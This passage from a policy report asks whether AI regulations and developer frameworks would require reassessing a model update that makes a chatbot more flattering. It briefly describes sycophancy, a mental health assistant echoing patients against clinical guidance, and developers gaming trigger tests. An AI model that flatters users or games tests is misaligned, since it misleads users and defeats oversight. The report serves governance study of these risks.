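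New York will be stricter about incidents and registration. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law, SB 315, will start in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch.

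### The developers' own rules

Because both states let developers define "substantial modification", the companies' own frameworks matter a great deal. The date of each version also matters, because companies revise their frameworks often.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment of models that were notably more capable than the last one assessed. A model qualified if its effective compute, the amount of computing adjusted for improvements in training methods, had grown roughly fourfold, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The flattering update would not meet the first condition. It could contribute to the second, but the assessment would look for catastrophic dangers rather than flattery. In February and August 2026, Anthropic also issued company-wide risk reports, which do not depend on the size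 of any one update.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a further assessment if a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The framework treats harmful manipulation as an ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a scale that could cause severe harm, and a model can flatter more often without getting better at this.

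The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to small updates if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. It tracks biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It no longer tracks persuasion, so it is less likely to catch a change in how a model influences people.

In November, OpenAI described new reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that take place before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. Because the timing of these reviews depends on a model's stage rather than the computing used to train it, they could catch even a small retraining. Whether they would stop the flattering update depends on whether OpenAI applies them to routine updates and what the reviewers look for. OpenAI's promise after April 2025 to block releases over problems such as a bad personality fits this case better than anything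 in its Preparedness Framework.

### Which rules would catch the flattering update?

| Rule | What decides | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A material change in propensities that undermines the case for acceptable risk | Probably, if the developer detects the change and links it to a systemic risk |
| EU threshold for companies that modify a model | More than one-third of the original training compute | No |
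| California's SB 53 | The developer's own definition of "substantially modified" | Only if the developer's framework requires it, and not for flattery as such |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same |
| Anthropic's policy, 2025 versions | A large gain in ability, or six months of improvements | Not by itself |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | New capabilities or materially better performance | No |
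| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A significant gain in ability or change in deployment | No |
| OpenAI's reviews, November 2026 | A model's move to staff use or release | Possibly, if the reviews cover routine updates |

The frameworks reasonably emphasize ability because companies wrote them to prevent catastrophes, and making a model more flattering doesn't enable it to help build a weapon. Reassessing every dangerous ability after each change of tone would waste evaluators' time. But a chatbot can harm many people without gaining any ability, and the catastrophe rules don't assign anyone to check for that.

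### Triggers for ability, drift and components

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing terms such as "material change" with three measurable triggers, each with its own consequence:

| Trigger | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Full re-evaluation |
| Drift | Responses to a large set of prompts move beyond an agreed distance | Updated documentation |
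| Component | A new system prompt, filter, router, tool or reasoning budget | An entry in a log within a fixed time |

A tester can measure drift by sending the old and new versions the same prompts and having software convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Responses with similar meanings get similar lists, so the tester can calculate how far the new version's responses as a whole have moved from the old version's.

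The flattering update would probably set off the drift trigger, because praise would appear in many responses. It would not set off the capability trigger, because the model's abilities and refusals stayed the same. The proposal would therefore require the developer to update its documentation, but not to carry out a new assessment of whether the change harmed users.

A simple fix would be to add measures of flattery, honesty and the treatment of people in distress to the tests used for the capability trigger. A large change in one of these behaviours could then require a targeted assessment of that behaviour, rather than a full re-evaluation that also covers biological weapons. Someone would still have to choose the behaviours and thresholds, which Abraham and Bucknall leave open.

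Whether an update needs an assessment also depends on which earlier version it is compared with. Suppose a rule requires an assessment when flattery rises by more than 5 percentage points. If each of eight updates adds 3 points and the developer compares each version only with the one before, flattery can rise by 24 points without an assessment. Comparing each version with the last one assessed would require an assessment at the second update.

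Developers could also train a model to do well on the trigger's tests while its behaviour changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but say this wouldn't eliminate the problem. They also expect companies to resist fixed thresholds, which would raise costs, expose them to more audits and limit their freedom to make unannounced changes.

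The component trigger would be the easiest to follow because a log entry takes little time. It would also cover changes that rules about weights don't, such as a new system prompt. But a company can't promptly log a change it doesn't know it has made. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally shortened a ChatGPT reasoning setting. A log of intended changes would have left this out, but regular drift tests might have revealed it.

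### Assessment by type of update

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, by The Future Society, proposes matching the amount of review to the kind of update. Updates that expand a model's capabilities, add features or bring it to new platforms would get comprehensive assessments. Minor performance improvements and changes to developers' tools could get a simplified assessment or none. The Future Society also thinks regulators should encourage safety improvements.

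An update that neither increases capabilities nor weakens safety features would not have to start the assessment from scratch, which would save work on routine changes. The Future Society takes this idea from the EU Code's treatment of "safely derived" models, which developers make from an existing model by methods such as distillation (training one model on another's output).

Its article begins with a case much like the flattering update. A healthcare startup builds a mental health assistant on another company's model, and after a seemingly routine update, the assistant starts to echo patients' wishes instead of clinical guidance. But the proposed categories could miss this update, because the model's developer might have described it as a minor improvement in conversational style, which would need little or no assessment.

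Sorting updates by their purpose works only if the purpose predicts the effects, and training often changes behaviour that the developer did not intend to change. A short behavioural test for every update would help detect such changes. If the test showed a marked rise in flattery, the update would no longer count as minor, whatever its purpose. Developers could still use the categories to decide how much further testing an update needed.

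### Plans approved in advance

The United States already has a system for repeated changes to medical devices. A 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and how it will manage their risks. It can then make those changes without new applications, as long as it follows the plan.

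A chatbot developer could write a similar plan for monthly retraining on new preference data. An evaluator might approve it on these conditions:

- The graders' instructions and the behaviour specification stay the same.
- Flattery rises by no more than 2 percentage points above the last fully assessed version.
- Refusals of harmful requests don't fall by more than an agreed amount.
- The developer keeps the earlier version ready for a rollback.

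The flattering update would fail the second condition by a wide margin, so it would need a new assessment. The tests would also have to be large enough to detect when an update exceeds the limit. If the assessed version fails on 5% of prompts, reliably detecting a rise to 7% takes about 2,200 independent prompts per version.

The comparison with medical devices has limits. Software that looks for tumours in scans has a narrow purpose, and doctors can often confirm later whether it was right. A general chatbot has no such narrow purpose, so a plan can limit only the behaviours that somebody thought to test. Also, no American agency licenses chatbots the way the FDA authorises medical devices.

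The EU Code contains the beginnings of such a plan. In their Model Reports, developers must outline the techniques they intend to use over the next six months and how later versions may differ in capabilities and propensities. They also list conditions that would undermine their case for acceptable risk. If they expressed these conditions as measured limits, outside evaluators could check routine updates against them. However, submitting the outline does not allow developers to skip later assessments under the Code.

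### A wait before stronger models build the next ones

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, so that people have time to examine the stronger model before it speeds up development.

A 60-day wait could cover one focused outside review, but probably not a broad assessment followed by time to fix any problems. METR took 52 days to deliver its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and 92 days to deliver its report on four companies.

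The delay would not apply to the flattering update, because that update is no more capable than the version it replaces. Delaying every retraining would be a mistake. ChatGPT's everyday model is updated so often that many updates would reach users only when their successors were nearly ready.

"Much stronger" is as vague as "substantially modified". A developer could divide a large improvement into several smaller updates, so that no model counted as much stronger than the one before. As with drift, each new model should be compared with the last one that went through the full process. The wait also puts developers at a disadvantage if rivals abroad don't observe it, which is a reason to limit it to the few models where moving quickly is most dangerous.

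### When review delays a safety fix

A strict rule can also keep a harmful model in service while people review its replacement. If retraining would prevent 1,500 harmful answers a week, a four-week review before release would allow 6,000 of them.

But the new version may have faults of its own. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it contains a serious fault causing 50,000 harmful answers a week, and the review would catch 80% of such faults. For each week that the fault would otherwise go unnoticed after release, the review prevents an average of

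0.05 × 0.80 × 50,000 = 2,000 harmful answers

The two risks are equal if the developer would take three weeks to notice the fault and withdraw the update. If that would happen within a week, releasing the fix first causes less harm. If the fault would go unnoticed for ten weeks, the review prevents 20,000 harmful answers and is well worth the delay. Good monitoring and a quick rollback therefore strengthen the case for releasing a safety fix early, though they help less with harm that is rare or slow to appear.

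The EU Code is unclear about whether urgent fixes need a new assessment. Retraining that greatly improves how a model treats people in distress materially changes its propensities, which the Code gives as an example of grounds for a new assessment. But the underlying criterion is whether the case for acceptable risk has become weaker, and a successful fix should make it stronger. A cautious developer might still complete the full assessment before releasing the fix. The AI Office could prevent needless delays by stating that urgent fixes may go ahead after a shorter test.

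An update should not be exempt from assessment just because it is labelled a safety update. OpenAI's October 2025 retraining of GPT-5 Instant made it much safer for people in distress but slightly less accurate on a factual test. The gain was worth the loss, but knowing that required measuring both. A sensible fast track for safety updates would require a short test for regressions, a gradual rollout and a full assessment within a few weeks of release.

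During a longer review, developers can often reduce harm by adding a filter, changing the prompt or rerouting requests. If the problem began with the latest update, they can also return to the previous version. If evaluators have already assessed that version, and its filters, tools and instructions have not changed, the rollback should not have to wait for another full assessment.
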